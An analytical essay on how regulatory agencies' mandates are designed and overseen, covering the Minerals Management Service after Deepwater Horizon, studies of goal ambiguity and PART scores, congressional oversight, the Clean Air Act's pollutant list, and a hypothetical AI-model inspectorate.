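In April 2010 an explosion destroyed the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that the oil company BP was leasing in the Gulf of Mexico. The explosion killed 11 people, and nearly 5 million barrels of oil escaped over the next three months. The spill was the largest offshore oil spill in U.S. history, according to AP's *Trump administration to rejoin offshore drilling agencies* (2026). The regulator was the Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department, with about 1,600 employees. Besides overseeing safety, it leased the seabed to oil companies and collected what they owed the government for oil and gas, on land and at sea.

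Many commentators blamed this combination. The government earned more when companies produced more, and strict safety rules would slow production, so an agency that collected the money had a reason to be lenient about safety. Congress had also let the agency keep some of the payments from oil companies. A month after the explosion, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that he would break up the agency because it had "three distinct and conflicting missions". By October 2011 it had become three bodies, for revenue, leasing and safety. Congress had split the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission in the 1970s for a similar reason, because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, Japan moved its nuclear regulator out of the ministry that promoted the industry.

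Carrigan accepts that the agency looks like a textbook case of conflicting goals, but doubts that revenue collection corrupted its safety work. Reformers had created the agency in 1982 to fix an arrangement that separated related tasks. The U.S. Geological Survey, a scientific agency, had supervised offshore drilling and collected royalties, while the Bureau of Land Management sold the leases. The Geological Survey collected royalties badly, and a commission estimated that underpayment and unreported oil cost the government several hundred million dollars a year. A House committee blamed the division of work between the two agencies for "neglect, duplication, and turf wars".

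Interior Secretary James Watt put offshore leasing and safety in one division of the new agency and revenue collection in another. The revenue division had its main office near Denver, and most of the offshore division worked along the Gulf coast. In 2008, 56% of the agency's accounting and budget staff were in Colorado and fewer than 1% were in Louisiana. That year, 69% of its engineers and investigators were in Louisiana and 5% were in Colorado. An inspector on a rig seems unlikely to have been thinking about the revenue division's targets.

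The two divisions seem, if anything, to have cooperated too little. When a company corrected its production figures, offshore staff didn't pass the corrections to the revenue staff, who therefore couldn't check whether the company had paid enough. A committee reviewing royalty collection in 2007 and government auditors in 2008 both recommended better coordination. The committee also found coordination more straightforward offshore than on land because only one bureau was involved. On land, two other bureaus had to send the agency production data, which were often incomplete or wrong. This comparison favors a single agency, though the offshore problems show that merging offices wasn't enough.

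Carrigan also points out that the agency struggled mainly with collecting revenue. From 1986 to 2009, government auditors published 34 reports mostly about its revenue collection and only seven mostly about its offshore work. If officials had been sacrificing safety to collect more money, one would expect the collection to have gone better. The payments the agency kept also gave officials little reason to be lax. They were rents on leases that weren't yet producing oil, so an official who wanted more rent would have had a reason to delay drilling, and Congress decided in advance how much the agency could keep.

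Revenue collection could still have harmed safety through the budget. Between 1983 and 1997, the offshore division's funding fell by 38% after inflation, and funding for its regulatory program fell by 24%, while the revenue division's staff grew by 48%. Carrigan finds that the two divisions' budgets tended to move in opposite directions, and takes this as a sign that they competed rather than conspired. But if Congress was taking money from the offshore division to repair revenue collection, then sharing an agency reduced the funding for safety inspections. Carrigan's analysis covers only 27 years and can't establish what caused the cuts.

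The agency's scandals don't settle the question either. In 2008 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that employees had accepted gifts from energy companies and had sex with company staff. Most of the report concerned a program in the revenue division. A later investigation found that safety inspectors in Louisiana had accepted meals and hunting trips from companies. One employee explained that many inspectors had worked for the same companies and grown up in the same towns. Such friendships could form whichever agency collected the royalties.

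Carrigan doesn't claim that the agency regulated well or that conflicting goals did no harm. Senior officials who oversaw both divisions might have let revenue influence safety, and Carrigan's statistics show that regulators that also have other functions perform worse on average. The conflict between leasing and safety was more serious than the one between revenue and safety, because the leasing and safety teams worked closely together. Some of the agency's scientists said managers overruled them when they warned of environmental risks. The agency began discussing safety management systems with the industry in 1991, but the resulting standards became mandatory only after the 2010 breakup.

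Carrigan attributes much of this leniency to presidents, Congress and the public, who from the mid-1990s wanted more domestic oil. This supports the view that politics can matter more than an agency's structure. But politicians could more easily put drilling ahead of safety because the same division was responsible for both. A separate safety agency might have been just as lenient, but it could not have justified its leniency by citing a responsibility for drilling.

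The Interior Department has since reversed part of the breakup. Secretary Doug Burgum's order of July 10, 2026, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, reunited leasing and safety in one bureau and left revenue collection separate. According to the order, the two-bureau structure led to duplicate management and computer systems, and the 2010 disaster was mainly due to failures by companies. An association of offshore developers told AP that overlapping agencies can cause inconsistency and delay. Senior lawmakers worried that the merger would weaken oversight (Northey and Stevenson, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, 2026), and former investigators of the old regulator warned of risks to safety (Stevenson, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*, 2026).

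Going by Carrigan's evidence, the department has restored the more troubling combination and kept apart the two functions that previously needed better coordination. Interior secretaries changed the structure by order in 1982, 2010 and 2026, all under an offshore drilling law that dates from 1953, so the law's wording can't explain the changes. The new bureau's director must report by July 2027 on what the bureau has done about safety and inspections.

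## Which kind of mandate lets performance be measured

The new offshore bureau's inspections will be easy to count, but a year without a major spill could reflect good regulation or luck. People who favor short lists of tasks expect a precise mandate to help, because outsiders then know what to check. Studies of U.S. federal agencies partly support them. Agencies with clearer goals tend to get better performance scores, and having many goals seems to do less harm than vague or conflicting ones. But some of the scores favored goals that were easy to measure, and the prevention of rare disasters is hard to measure however a mandate is worded.

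### Four kinds of goal ambiguity

Scholars have long complained that government agencies have vague goals, but for decades few tested whether vague goals do any harm. *Goal ambiguity in US Federal Agencies* (Chun and Rainey, 2005) made such tests possible by dividing goal ambiguity into four dimensions and measuring each one in a study of 115 agencies.

Mission comprehension ambiguity is how hard an agency's mission is to understand and explain. A readability formula, which counts long words and long sentences, can roughly measure this in a mission statement.

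Directive goal ambiguity is the leeway officials have in turning a general mission into specific actions. Lee (2006), in *The Political Environment of Public Organizations*, explains that Chun and Rainey measured this ambiguity by dividing the pages of rules an agency had issued by the pages of law it administered. They reasoned that a vague law needs more rules to explain it.

Evaluative goal ambiguity is the leeway in judging whether an agency has made progress. The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 required agencies to publish performance indicators. Coders classified each indicator, and an agency's ambiguity score was the share of its indicators that were subjective or counted work instead of results. A job-training agency counts work if it reports the number of courses it ran instead of the share of trainees who found jobs.

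Priority goal ambiguity is the leeway in deciding which goals come first. The score combined the number of long-term goals and annual targets in an agency's documents, so an agency with many goals scored high even if its leaders had ranked them clearly.

Priority goal ambiguity, measured this way, is close to what this study of mandates calls breadth, while directive and evaluative ambiguity are closer to vagueness. Breadth and vagueness didn't go together in the sample. In Lee's summary of the results, regulators had less priority ambiguity than non-regulatory agencies but more directive and evaluative ambiguity, which means they tended to have fewer but vaguer goals.

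The evaluative measure seems the most reliable. Two coders working separately produced almost the same scores, and across 24 agencies the scores correlated at 0.52 with government auditors' grades for unclear performance plans. The page ratio correlated at only 0.29 with another measure of directive ambiguity. Another obvious weakness is that a precise law ordering an agency to write hundreds of technical standards would produce a high ratio too. But the page ratio is the only one of these three measures based on the law itself. The other two are based on plans that agencies wrote, and an agency can write a clear plan under a vague law.

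In a second paper, *Goal ambiguity and organizational performance in US Federal agencies* (2005), Chun and Rainey compared the four dimensions of goal ambiguity with measures of managerial effectiveness, customer service, productivity and work quality from a 2000 survey of federal employees. Agencies with more directive or evaluative ambiguity scored lower on all four measures, even after Chun and Rainey controlled for many other differences between agencies. Agencies with more priority ambiguity scored lower on managerial effectiveness. Mission comprehension ambiguity doesn't appear among the main findings, so a mission statement that is hard to read may do little damage.

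The ambiguity scores came from documents and the performance scores from employees, so pessimistic employees can't have produced both. But the survey recorded employees' opinions of their agency's performance, and employees who can't see the results of their work may call it unproductive for that reason alone. Researchers have also used a different kind of evidence, from the White House.

### The Program Assessment Rating Tool

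From 2002 to 2008, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which prepares the president's budget, scored almost every federal program with a questionnaire called the Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART). By early 2007 it had scored about 1,000 programs. Jung (2009), in *Goals, Ambiguity, and Performance in U.S. Federal Programs and Agencies*, describes PART as the latest in a series of attempts to tie budgets to results that began under President Johnson in 1966. The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 was an earlier attempt, but critics found that it produced too many ambiguous measures, which budget officials mostly ignored.

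PART had about 30 questions, most of which applied to every program. OMB's examiners answered each one yes or no, after discussion with the agency, and gave each of four sections a score from 0 to 100. The overall score was a weighted average:

overall = 0.2 × design + 0.1 × planning + 0.2 × management + 0.5 × results

A program that got 40 for results and full marks for everything else would score 70 overall. OMB also gave each program a rating, from "Effective" down to "Ineffective". A fifth rating, "Results Not Demonstrated", was for programs that had no acceptable performance measures or no data. An agency had to support each "yes" answer with evidence, or it got a "no".

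Jung used PART to study 767 programs and found that each of three kinds of goal ambiguity was associated with lower PART scores: having no definite target, having no timetable, and being hard to evaluate. The published version, *Extending the Theory of Goal Ambiguity to Programs* (Jung 2014), reports the same pattern after allowing for other influences on the scores, including possible bias.

But PART rewarded clear goals by design. One of its planning questions was whether the program had "a limited number of specific, ambitious, long-term performance goals" that focused on outcomes. The results section then covered whether the program had met its goals. A program whose only goal is to "improve rural health" loses planning points because the goal isn't specific, and it will probably lose results points too because it can't prove that it met the goal. A program that does equally good work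 but has a goal of opening 50 new clinics by 2006 can gain points in both sections. PART scores would therefore fall as goals became more ambiguous, even if clear goals did nothing to improve performance.

Jung also tried a measure that didn't depend on the examiners' judgment of results. For each of 97 agencies, Jung calculated how much of each program's targets had been achieved and averaged the results. Agencies with more ambiguous goals scored lower on this measure too. The measure is a useful check, but it favors agencies that set low targets. An agency that plans 100 inspections and carries out 100 scores 100%, while one that plans 200 and carries out 150 scores 75%.

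*Organizational goal characteristics and public duty motivation in U.S. federal agencies* (Jung and Rainey, 2011) provides a more independent test because it compares measures of goal ambiguity from PART with a separate 2005 survey of federal employees. Where goals were more ambiguous, employees were less likely to say that a sense of public duty motivated them to do a good job. This fits Wilson's idea that staff work better when they agree on what the job is, though motivation isn't the same as performance.

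PART scores had limited consequences. OMB said that a low score would not automatically reduce a program's budget, and government auditors found that the scores for 2004 affected funding only for small programs. The Obama administration moved to replace PART and asked agencies to choose a limited number of high-priority goals (Heinrich 2012). Researchers kept using the scores because few others covered nearly the whole government, so even papers published years later describe agencies as they were in the Bush period.

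### Regulators with a second job

Carrigan found little sign that revenue collection had corrupted safety work at the Minerals Management Service. Carrigan also used PART to look for a wider pattern across 144 agencies, sorted by whether they ran regulatory programs, other programs or both. The comparison used only the results section of PART, so that good planning would not count as good performance, and gave larger programs more weight.

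| Type of agency | Number of agencies | Average results score |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation only | 11 | 63.3 |
| No regulation | 95 | 56.2 |
| Both | 38 | 47.9 |

The agencies with both kinds of program scored an average of 9 points lower than the rest. The gap was 9.5 points after Carrigan allowed for funding and the agencies' political leanings, and about the same when Carrigan compared agencies in the same department. If legislatures tend to break up mixed agencies that fail, the true gap may be larger, since the worst ones would be missing from the data.

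The details of this result are less favorable to narrow mandates, because they show that combining different kinds of work doesn't always go with poor performance. If mixed agencies neglected regulation for their other work, their regulatory programs should have done worse than the rest, but the two kinds of program had almost identical averages, 49.0 and 48.2. Carrigan also looked at agencies that combined other kinds of work, such as making loans, funding research or giving grants, with something else. In five of six cases, the difference in scores was too small to distinguish from chance. The exception was agencies that combined services delivered directly by federal employees with other programs.

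To test whether unclear goals explained the gap, Carrigan used government surveys from 2006 and 2008 in which employees said whether they knew how their work related to their agency's goals and priorities. In mixed agencies 29% strongly agreed that they did, compared with 32% elsewhere. Agencies where more employees strongly agreed also had better PART scores, but controlling for this reduced the gap by only about 14%, from 9.5 points to 8.2. When Carrigan compared agencies within the same department, employees' clarity about goals no longer had a detectable effect, and the gap remained.

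A single survey question is a crude measure of ambiguity, because an employee may know exactly how her work serves one goal without knowing whether that goal matters more than another. Carrigan considered whether survey errors could have hidden a larger effect, and concluded that they could have exaggerated it instead. The 14% is therefore a rough estimate, but it gives little reason to think that stating the same goals more clearly would have closed the gap.

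Conflict between goals may matter more. Agencies with more programs perform worse on average, and Carrigan attributes this largely to conflicting relationships with the people or firms they deal with. An official who must help oil companies find places to drill, and then fine them for drilling carelessly, faces this conflict even if the law describes both duties clearly, while an official who runs five grant programs for the same universities may not.

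This evidence suggests that a legislature should care more about which tasks it lists than how many. A formal model in *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) also supports keeping conflicting tasks together when the work behind them needs coordination, even though uncertainty about priorities harms performance.

In Carrigan's main analysis, the mix of functions, political leanings and funding together accounted for only 11% of the variation in scores. Politics seems to have mattered at least as much as structure. Lavertu, Lewis and Moynihan (2011) call PART "ostensibly nonpartisan", and *Administrative Reform, Political Ideology, and Bureaucratic Effort* notes that liberal agencies and programs fared worse under it. In Carrigan's data, agencies about as conservative as the Interior Department tended to score 11 points higher than agencies about as liberal as the Labor Department, a larger gap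 than the one between mixed agencies and the rest. The scores don't show whether the Republican White House marked liberal programs harshly or ran them badly.

### Clear goals or easy problems

A passport office can promise to process every application within six weeks and can easily check whether it did. An agency that tries to reduce drug addiction has vaguer goals because nobody is sure what works, and it will probably have worse results for the same reason. Researchers who compare the two will find that clear goals go with good performance, but giving the addiction agency a six-week deadline wouldn't reduce addiction.

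Lee found some evidence of this problem. Agencies that dealt with more complex policy problems had more directive and evaluative ambiguity, and agencies that got more attention from Congress, the president and the media had more evaluative and priority ambiguity. Lee argues that political attention makes goals less clear. But agencies in trouble also attract attention, and Congress often responds to a scandal by giving an agency something new to do, so poor performance could cause ambiguous goals as well as result from them.

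Statistical controls reduce these problems but don't remove them, because nobody has a good measure of how hard an agency's job is. A more convincing study would follow agencies after a legislature clarified their mandates and compare them with similar agencies whose mandates stayed the same. The studies by Chun and Rainey and by Carrigan instead compare different agencies over roughly the same period.

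PART scores may also leave out any benefits of an ambiguous goal. *A Conceptual Framework for Analysis of Goal Ambiguity in Public Organizations* (Rainey and Jung, 2015) reviews claims that ambiguity has good effects as well as bad ones. An agency with a general duty could drop its planned work to deal with a new poison, save hundreds of lives and still score badly on PART because it missed its targets for the year.

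### The accident and the slow illness

Goal displacement occurs when an agency replaces its real goal with an easier or more measurable one. The multitask argument predicts this wherever an agency rewards officials for the countable part of their job. Carrigan and Poole describe two American cases in which an agency concentrated on one part of its work and neglected another that the law also required.

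The U.S. Occupational Safety and Health Administration is responsible for both safety and health at work, but it has traditionally spent much more time on safety rules. Carrigan and Poole attribute this to safety hazards being easier to identify, not to a belief that they are more important. When a worker falls from a scaffold, the date, the place and probably the cause are clear. A worker who breathes in a dangerous dust may fall ill 30 years later, after several other jobs and perhaps a lifetime of smoking, so no inspector can point to an illness that a new health rule prevented this year.

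The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve new medicines and monitor those already on the market. It has a strong reputation for the science behind its approvals, but has given less attention to monitoring drugs afterwards. As a result, when an approved drug turns out to harm some patients, much of the regulation happens through lawsuits. Carrigan and Poole think the FDA chose this emphasis to avoid criticism and keep decisions about controversial drugs out of politics, so ease of measurement is only part of the explanation. But approvals are easy to measure, because each one has an applicant, a deadline and a decision.

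Even if the FDA reviews drugs well before approving them, it still needs to monitor them afterward. Suppose a drug causes a fatal reaction in one patient in 10,000, and the company tests it on 3,000 people. The trial has only about a 26% chance of including even one case, so the FDA could review the trial without error and still approve the drug. If a million people then take the drug, about 100 of them will die from it.

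Both agencies already had the neglected work on their lists, but a legislature can also ask for a measure that responds sooner. Inspectors can measure the dust in the air at a sample of factories, even though they can't count the cancers they prevented this year. A drug regulator can report how many of the follow-up studies it asked for are late. These measures are useful only if less dust means less illness and the studies can detect rare harms, and the agencies would need to check both from time to time.

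### Disasters that don't happen

An agency that prevents common accidents can see whether their number falls, but one that prevents rare disasters usually has nothing to count. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 2% a year under a useless regulator and 1% under a good one. Although the good regulator halves the risk, ten years without a disaster is likely under either, with a probability of about 90% (0.99¹⁰) under the good regulator and 82% (0.98¹⁰) under the useless one.

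Now suppose a parliamentary committee starts out thinking that the regulator is equally likely to be good or useless. After ten years without a disaster, the probability that it is good is:

0.904 / (0.904 + 0.817) ≈ 0.53

A decade without a disaster should raise the committee's confidence that the regulator is good only from 50% to 53%. Reaching 95% would take about 290 years without a disaster. A disaster in the first year should lower the committee's confidence from 50% to 33%, which still leaves a one-in-three chance that the regulator was good but unlucky. This drop is much larger than the gain from a quiet decade, which helps explain why agencies get so much blame for disasters and so little credit for quiet years.

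The wording of the mandate doesn't affect this calculation. A precise objective makes an agency's results measurable only when those results appear often enough. "Prevent meltdowns at nuclear reactors" is narrow and fairly precise, and everyone would know if the agency failed, but its success would be almost impossible to see because meltdowns are rare anyway. The performance of a central bank with an inflation target is much easier to measure because prices change every month.

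The 11 agencies in Carrigan's data that only regulated nevertheless had the highest average score. With so few agencies, the difference could be due to chance. PART also measured programs against goals that agencies set and OMB accepted, and a safety regulator could choose goals it could measure. A regulator could therefore score well without proving that it had prevented a disaster.

Regulators often track warning signs instead, such as near misses, faults found by inspectors, and how long companies took to repair them. Near misses and faults are more common than disasters, so luck affects the numbers less, but they can be hard to interpret. An increase in reported near misses may mean that an industry has become more dangerous or that workers have become more willing to report them. A regulator that gets credit for low numbers also has a reason not to search very hard for problems.

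Another approach is to test the regulator. An outside team could hide 20 known faults in equipment and see how many the inspectors find. If they find 18, the committee has learned in a few weeks how well they detect such faults, which it couldn't learn from ten years without incidents. However, the test covers only faults that somebody thought to hide, so it reveals little about whether inspectors would notice a new kind of danger.

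### A scorecard for the AI inspectorate

The invented AI inspectorate would have all these difficulties. Under mandate B, it must test new models for cyber, biological and chemical misuse and report every year. Suppose developers release 12 new models in a year and each needs one test per hazard, so the inspectorate must run 36 tests. It completes 33, and the three missing tests are all biological. An outside team has also secretly altered 20 models to help with one of the listed kinds of attack, and the inspectors catch 18 of them.

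Mandate A requires the inspectorate to "reduce serious risks from advanced AI". The table compares what a yearly scorecard could contain under each mandate.

| | Mandate A | Mandate B |
|---|---|---|
| Work required | No fixed amount | 36 tests |
| Work completed | Whatever the inspectorate did, with no total to compare it with | 33 of 36, with three biological tests missing |
| Skill at testing | The same hidden-danger check, for any hazard the inspectorate chooses | 18 of 20 hidden dangers found |
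| Yearly report | Not required | Published or not |
| Reduction in risk | The purpose of the mandate, but with no reliable figure | No reliable figure, and not something the law asks for |

An advantage of Mandate B is that the committee can check whether the inspectorate did its work and ask why the biological tests are missing. But most of the scorecard counts work instead of results, so by Chun and Rainey's method the inspectorate could have high evaluative ambiguity despite its short and fairly precise list. It could also reach 36 tests next year by making each test shorter. The hidden-danger check would help to expose this, as long as the inspectors couldn't tell which models the outside team had altered.

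Under mandate A, the inspectorate would have to set most of its own performance measures. It could announce in January that it will test every new model for cyber misuse, study whether chatbots encourage self-harm, and ask developers to correct any serious problems it finds. In December the committee could check how much of this the inspectorate had done and how many of the problems developers had corrected. The number of problems corrected is a closer measure of risk reduction than the number of tests, and mandate B doesn't require anyone to record it.

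This scorecard is weak because the inspectorate would choose what it is measured on. Its director could pick easy targets, or drop biological testing after a bad year and call it a change of priorities. Under mandate B, the director would need a new law to drop that testing. A committee that wanted to keep mandate A could ask for the priorities before the year begins, require a written reason for any change, and have someone outside the inspectorate choose the hidden dangers.

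## How legislatures and courts hold an agency to its mandate

A parliamentary committee that notices three biological tests are missing still has to get somebody to do them. Legislatures can write controls into the law that creates an agency and put pressure on the agency once it is running. Courts can order the agency to perform a duty or stop it from exceeding its powers. An enumerated mandate makes most of these controls easier to use, but mainly for the items it lists.

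### Controls before and after

The older American way to control an agency was to write a detailed law. *Congressional Oversight of EPA* recounts that Congress used to regulate only a few subjects, so its committees knew them well enough to settle the details by statute. Legislators can also prescribe the procedures an agency must follow. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a U.S. agency that wants to make a rule must usually publish a draft, take comments and give reasons. Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued in 1987 that such procedures help legislators control agencies, because the groups that supported a law can object before the agency commits itself.

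Once an agency is running, legislators can cut its budget or forbid it to spend money on a specific activity. In 1980 Congress let the Federal Trade Commission's funding lapse briefly in a dispute over the agency's rules. According to Carrigan and Poole, many scholars think an agency's need for yearly funding gives politicians more control over it than the power to dismiss its leaders does.

Hearings take less effort. The U.S. Constitution doesn't mention them, but its framers assumed that Congress would question officials much as the House of Commons questioned ministers, according to Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016). Audits are more thorough than hearings, but they only help if somebody acts on the findings. For example, auditors repeatedly reported problems with revenue collection at the Minerals Management Service, but the problems persisted.

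A sunset clause should be the strongest of these controls, because the agency closes unless it persuades the legislature to renew it. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and most other states soon copied it. Congress more often sets an end date for an agency's authorization to receive money and then keeps funding the agency after it passes, so the deadline puts little pressure on the agency. For example, the authorization of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives markets, expired in 2013, and Congress went on funding it.

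Scholars disagree about how much Congress oversees agencies. Selin and Moore (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, found that Congress does so more often and in more ways than scholars had thought, while MacDonald (2023) documents a long decline in oversight and asks whether it extends to other committees. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, considers Congress poorly designed for oversight but concludes that its oversight significantly changes what agencies do.

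### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) compared two ways for legislators to find out that an agency has strayed from its mandate. In a police patrol, legislators or their staff examine a sample of the agency's decisions, whether or not anyone has complained. In a fire-alarm system, they give citizens, companies and interest groups the means to inspect and challenge the agency's decisions, and step in when somebody complains. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress had seemed neglectful because observers looked only for patrols. Legislators had good reason to prefer alarms, which took little of their time and let them take credit for helping the people who complained.

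A committee that patrols an agency by checking a sample of its decisions can easily miss the ones that overstep its mandate. If the agency oversteps in 10 of its 500 decisions and the committee examines 25 at random, it has only about a 40% chance of finding any of the 10.

Alarms can be false. Suppose an agency oversteps in one decision out of five, and the company affected always complains when it does. If the company also complains about 60% of lawful decisions, simply because it dislikes them, then the chance that any given complaint is justified is:

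0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 0.29

If the company complains about only 10% of lawful decisions, the chance rises to 71%. A clear mandate can help bring this about, because legislators can check a complaint against the text and the company has less to gain from an unfounded one. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, reworked the theory around what legislators can learn. Earlier scholars had tended to assume either that officials would always mislead legislators or that oversight would solve the problem.

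Fire-alarm oversight also depends on someone responding to the alarm. Hall and Miler (2008) point out that careful statutes and procedures reduce but don't remove the need for legislators to intervene, and that the procedures sometimes work only if a legislator does.

Alarms raised by outsiders work well when a mandate is enumerated. If the hypothetical AI inspectorate skips biological tests required by mandate B, a biosecurity charity can count the missing tests and a legislator can quickly confirm the count. But alarms don't work for hazards that the list omits. A parent worried about chatbots and self-harm can only ask for a new law, because the inspectorate has no duty to address that hazard.

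Under mandate A, the parent can complain, but the inspectorate can reply that other risks are more serious. To judge that reply, a committee would have to examine those risks and what the inspectorate did about them, which amounts to a patrol. A broad mandate therefore makes patrols more necessary. It also makes them more work, because there is more to examine.

Under any mandate, oversight that relies on complaints is better at detecting excessive strictness than neglect. A developer knows at once when inspectors demand too much, but the people a future attack would harm don't know they are at risk, so they can't complain that inspectors demanded too little.

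### When legislatures write long laws

Epstein and O'Halloran found that Congress leaves agencies less discretion when the other party holds the presidency. Huber and Shipan (2002) tested a fuller theory on U.S. state laws in *The Design of Laws Across Separation of Powers Systems*, a chapter of their book *Deliberate Discretion?*. They collected every law states enacted over two years that affected recipients of Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. They measured discretion by word count, treating longer laws as leaving officials less of it. Idaho, for example, passed a short, general law authorizing an agency to set up managed care, while Texas specified the system in much more detail.

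In Huber and Shipan's theory, legislators who disagree with officials write a long law only if they have the time and expertise to do so and both chambers agree on the text. They have less reason to include detail if they can correct the agency later, for example by vetoing its rules. The Medicaid laws broadly fitted this theory. Conflict with the governor led to longer laws mainly in states with professional legislatures, whose members had the resources to write them.

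States wrote the longest Medicaid laws when their courts were moderately likely to intervene on the legislature's behalf. Extra detail adds little if judges will enforce the legislature's wishes anyway, and it is wasted if they never will.

Word count is a crude measure, since a law can be long because it grants powers. Huber and Shipan found that the longer Medicaid laws contained more text on patients, providers and most other subjects, and that most of the text concerned policy rather than procedure. Length is therefore a reasonable sign of precision, but not of narrowness. The Texas law was long because it settled the details of one program.

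*Measuring Discretion and Delegation in Legislative Texts* (Vannoni, Ash and Morelli, 2020) used a computer program to find who "shall" or "may" do what in each sentence of the laws U.S. states passed during the 20th century. After a state introduced a merit system, which protected officials from political hiring and firing, its laws tended to contain more legal provisions. This fits the idea that legislators give more instructions to officials they can't otherwise control. However, the program makes many mistakes. On European laws a researcher had coded by hand, its counts explained 44% of the variation in delegated powers but only 6% in constraints.

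The federal pattern is less uniform. Shaffer (2021) examined nearly all federal laws from 1990 to 2014 and found that divided government was associated with more complex arrangements for carrying out important laws, but not everyday ones. Farhang (2021) found that Congress writes regulatory policy in more detail when it relies on lawsuits and courts to supplement or replace agencies' work.

These studies explain where detailed laws come from better than they explain whether those laws work. Legislators write them when they distrust the officials involved, so an agency with a long statute may perform badly because of the conflict that produced the statute. The studies also suggest that a legislature with few staff may write a vague mandate without having decided that vagueness is best.

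### Too many overseers

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, a national commission urged Congress to put one committee in each chamber in charge of homeland security. Instead, 108 committees and subcommittees ended up overseeing the Department of Homeland Security. More overseers might notice more mistakes, but they might also give conflicting orders or leave the work to one another.

Clinton, Lewis and Selin (2014), in *Influencing the Bureaucracy*, tested these possibilities by surveying executives who ran federal programs. They sent the survey to 6,690 executives during 2007 and 2008, and 2,225 of them, from 128 agencies and bureaus, answered at least part of it. The executives estimated how many committees actively oversaw their agency and rated how much influence congressional committees and the White House each had over its policies. Clinton and colleagues subtracted each executive's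 rating for the committees from the one for the White House, so scores could range from −4 (Congress dominated) to +4 (the White House dominated).

Clinton and colleagues found that the White House had more influence relative to Congress where more committees were involved. When they compared agencies, each step up the survey's scale, such as from one or two committees to three or four, shifted the balance towards the president by 0.22 points. Moving from no committees to nine or more was roughly enough to reduce Congress's influence from "a good bit" to "some" while the president's stayed the same. When they compared executives within the same agency, each step shifted the balance by only 0.07 points.

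The study found little sign of the reverse explanation, that committees had crowded around agencies the president already dominated, and committee boundaries seldom change in the short term. Disagreement between committees doesn't seem to be the whole explanation either. In 25 of the 30 agencies that could be examined, at least one committee was to the left of the agency's career staff and at least one was to the right, but the number of committees predicted presidential influence better than the distance between their views. This suggests that the difficulty of coordinating many committees matters, though 30 agencies are too few to be sure.

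The study measured perceptions, two-thirds of the executives didn't reply, and at the time Democrats controlled Congress while the president was a Republican. The result also concerns relative influence, so an agency with many overseers could still follow Congress's direction. But it is evidence against the idea that more committees automatically mean more control.

A broad mandate probably puts an agency under more committees, because legislatures divide committee work by subject. An agency that deals with farming, trade and public health can fall under the committees for all three. Members also want a say in anything their voters care about. The executives from the Department of Agriculture named 21 different committees between them, while those from the National Labor Relations Board, which has a much narrower job, named three.

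Across all the agencies, however, the link was weak. Clinton and colleagues counted how many of 17 policy areas each agency worked in, and this count had a correlation of only 0.17 with the number of committees overseeing the agency. They estimated that adding ten policy areas would raise the number of committees by about a third of a step on the survey's scale, or less than one committee. Being responsible for one of President Bush's priorities had about the same effect as adding ten policy areas. A legislature can therefore give an agency a broad mandate and still put one committee in charge of it, if the other committees allow it.

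### Hazardous air pollutants, 1970 to 2022

The U.S. Clean Air Act is an unusually good comparison because Congress tried both kinds of mandate on the same problem. In 1970 Congress named no hazardous air pollutants itself but told the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to list those that "in the judgment of the Administrator" might contribute to an increase in deaths or serious illness. After listing a pollutant, EPA had 180 days to propose a limit and another 180 days to make it final. The limit had to protect public health with "an ample margin of safety".

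By 1990 EPA had listed eight pollutants: asbestos, beryllium, mercury, vinyl chloride, benzene, radionuclides, inorganic arsenic and coke oven emissions. It had set limits for all except coke oven emissions.

The problem was partly the breadth of the duty and partly that officials had wide discretion over whether to list a pollutant but very little over what happened next. Some chemicals may cause cancer at any dose, so an ample margin of safety could mean no emissions at all, which might close whole industries. Listing a chemical started a timed process towards that result, so officials avoided listing them.

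Fire-alarm oversight, which relies on outside groups to challenge an agency, worked only after EPA had listed a pollutant as hazardous. Environmental groups sued over radionuclides, which were on the list, and in 1984 a federal judge held EPA's head, William Ruckelshaus, in contempt for failing to issue emission limits for them. If a pollutant wasn't on the list, the agency could usually answer that the law left the matter to its judgment.

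In 1990 Congress listed about 190 substances in the statute itself. One of them, hydrogen sulfide, was included by clerical error, and its removal in 1991 left 189. Congress also changed how EPA was to set the limits.

| | 1970 law | 1990 law |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the pollutants | EPA | Congress, though EPA could add or remove some |
| Basis for the limits | Health, with an ample margin of safety | For most existing plants, what the cleanest 12% achieved, followed by a review of the remaining risk |
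| Time allowed | About a year after listing | Ten years for all industries, with the first 40 categories due in two |
| Result | Eight pollutants listed and seven regulated in 20 years | Standards for 174 categories of industry by 2004 |

EPA missed many of the new deadlines and finished about four years late. But outsiders could now sue over each missed date, and the law also required states to set limits plant by plant if EPA was more than 18 months late with a standard, which companies had reason to fear. EPA estimates that the standards cut toxic emissions by more than a million tons a year.

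The list doesn't account for all of the improvement, because Congress had also replaced the health test that made EPA reluctant to list anything. If Congress had kept that test, EPA might have spent the 1990s in court over 189 possible bans. If Congress had changed the test but left the list to EPA, the agency might have listed many more pollutants on its own.

Power plants offer some evidence that specific duties mattered. Congress told EPA to study their emissions and regulate them if that was "appropriate and necessary", rather than putting them on the same timetable as other industries. EPA issued its standards for mercury and other toxic emissions from these plants in December 2011, 21 years after the law passed. Power companies were also unusually influential, which may be why Congress left the question open.

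The list also made it harder for EPA to regulate less. EPA decided in 2000 that power plants should be regulated, then tried in 2005 to reverse that decision and remove them from its list of industries. A federal appeals court overturned the removal in 2008 because EPA hadn't made the findings the law required. Under the 1970 wording, EPA could avoid regulating something by never listing it, and then had no removal to justify.

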